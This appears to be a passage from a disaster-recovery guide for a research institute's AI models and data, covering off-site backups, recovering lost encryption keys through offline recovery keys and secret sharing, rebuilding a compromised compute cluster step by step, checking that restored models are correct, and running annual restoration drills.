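A public model page depends on a company that can have an outage, suspend an account by mistake or change its terms. The institute can keep a second copy of each published model with another host, and put the address and signed list of hashes on its own website.

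Two copies in the same cloud account are both at risk if someone takes over the account or a billing dispute closes it. At least one backup should be under a different account with a different provider. The institute should also check what it would need to restore that backup. If logging in to the backup store requires the identity system, and the identity system's only backup is in that store, neither can be restored. A printed procedure and a separate emergency login prevent this. Eindhoven's experience is a reason to set off an alarm whenever that login is used.

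The institute can't keep an exact copy of everything it depends on. For example, if an outside company withdraws a model that the institute uses to label data, the institute can't restore it. The institute should save the labels as it receives them and test a downloadable model as a substitute.

### Recovering a lost master key

If the only copy of a master key is in a cloud provider's key service, losing the account means losing every file that depends on the key, including the backups. The institute can prevent this by wrapping each data key twice, once with the normal master key and once with a recovery key that it keeps offline. The second set of wrapped keys takes up almost no space.

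If only one person holds the recovery key, they could lose or misuse it. Secret sharing divides the key among several people so that a chosen number of them must combine their shares to recover it. In the simplest version, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. If the secret is 7, the line might pass through (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16), and each holder gets one of these points. Any two holders can work out the line and find the 7, but a single point could lie on a line for any secret. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic that prevents partial clues about the secret.

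The institute might require three of five shares to reconstruct a key. If each holder independently has a 10 percent chance of being unavailable, the chance that fewer than three are available is about 0.9 percent. The institute should keep at least one share at another site, and the holders should reconstruct a test key once a year.

When a model's key is lost, staff should first make sure that nobody restarts a job that has the model open, because the job's memory may contain the only readable copy. They can then cancel any scheduled deletion of the key, try to restore it from the key service's backup, and bring together the people who hold shares of the key. If these steps fail, an authorised job can save the model from memory under a new key. If that isn't possible either, the institute has to retrain the model.

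### Rebuilding a compromised cluster

An intruder with administrator rights may have left programs or accounts anywhere, so the institute should rebuild machines from trusted copies instead of trying to clean them. Each step in this order depends on the ones before it:

1. **Clean administration machines.** Install new laptops from trusted media, and use them for all the later steps.
2. **Network and logs.** Build an isolated network that blocks all traffic by default, with a new log server. Keep the old logs and disks for investigators.
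3. **Identity system.** Create new administrator accounts, and check every old account before restoring it.
4. **Key service.** Restore the keys needed to read backups, but use new master keys for new files.
5. **Build system and package mirror.** Rebuild them from reviewed code, because they supply software to everything else.
6. **Storage and scheduler.** Restore data to a quarantined area first, from backups made before the intrusion.
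7. **Compute and login nodes.** Install them from new images, and start with a few machines.
8. **Users and projects.** Issue new credentials, and reopen projects in the order set by the RTOs.

The institute should not reconnect the new network to the old one, even to save time copying data. It also needs machines to rebuild on. The British Library could begin rebuilding on equipment it had approved and bought before the attack. An institute that can't afford spare machines could arrange in advance to use a partner's cluster or a cloud service for its most urgent work.

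Old research code may not run on new machines, so each important checkpoint should have a saved copy of its container, lock file and settings, with a note of the driver version it needs.

### Checking that a restored model is the right one

A hash check works only if the institute recorded the hashes of the right version. The list of hashes should date from before the earliest sign of intrusion and cover the weights, the settings, the tokeniser (the files that split text into tokens) and any adapters. Without such a list, even a small loss is hard to trace. Leipzig University's *2025 storage outage* (2025) reports possible damage to about 20,000 files, less than 0.01 percent of the total, but the university had no direct way to list them and asked users to check their own.

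The next test is to run the model on a fixed set of prompts and compare its token probabilities with saved values. Small differences are normal on a different chip, so the institute should decide beforehand how much difference to accept. For a training checkpoint, the team can also resume the run for 50 steps on the original data and compare the training error with the old log. This can reveal missing training state, which can make a model resume badly even when its weights are correct.

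A retrained model will fail the hash check even if nothing is wrong. It needs a new version number and the full set of evaluations, because users may otherwise assume that earlier safety results still apply.

The institute should practise a full restoration at least once a year. The British Library recommends regular practice for a total outage as well as for the loss of single systems. A useful drill would be:

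1. Choose a checkpoint and a dataset at random, and tell the team that the cluster, the identity system and the main cloud account are unavailable.
2. Restore both on an isolated machine, using only the printed procedure, the backup store and the recovery key.
3. Check the hashes, run the fixed prompts and resume training for 50 steps.
4. Record the time from the announcement to the first successful training step, and compare it with the RTO.
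5. Compare the age of the restored files with the RPO.
6. Try to delete a locked backup from an administrator's account. The store should refuse and raise an alarm.

If the restoration takes three days and the recovery time objective (RTO) is 24 hours, the institute has to pay for a faster method or have the person who accepts risk approve a longer outage.
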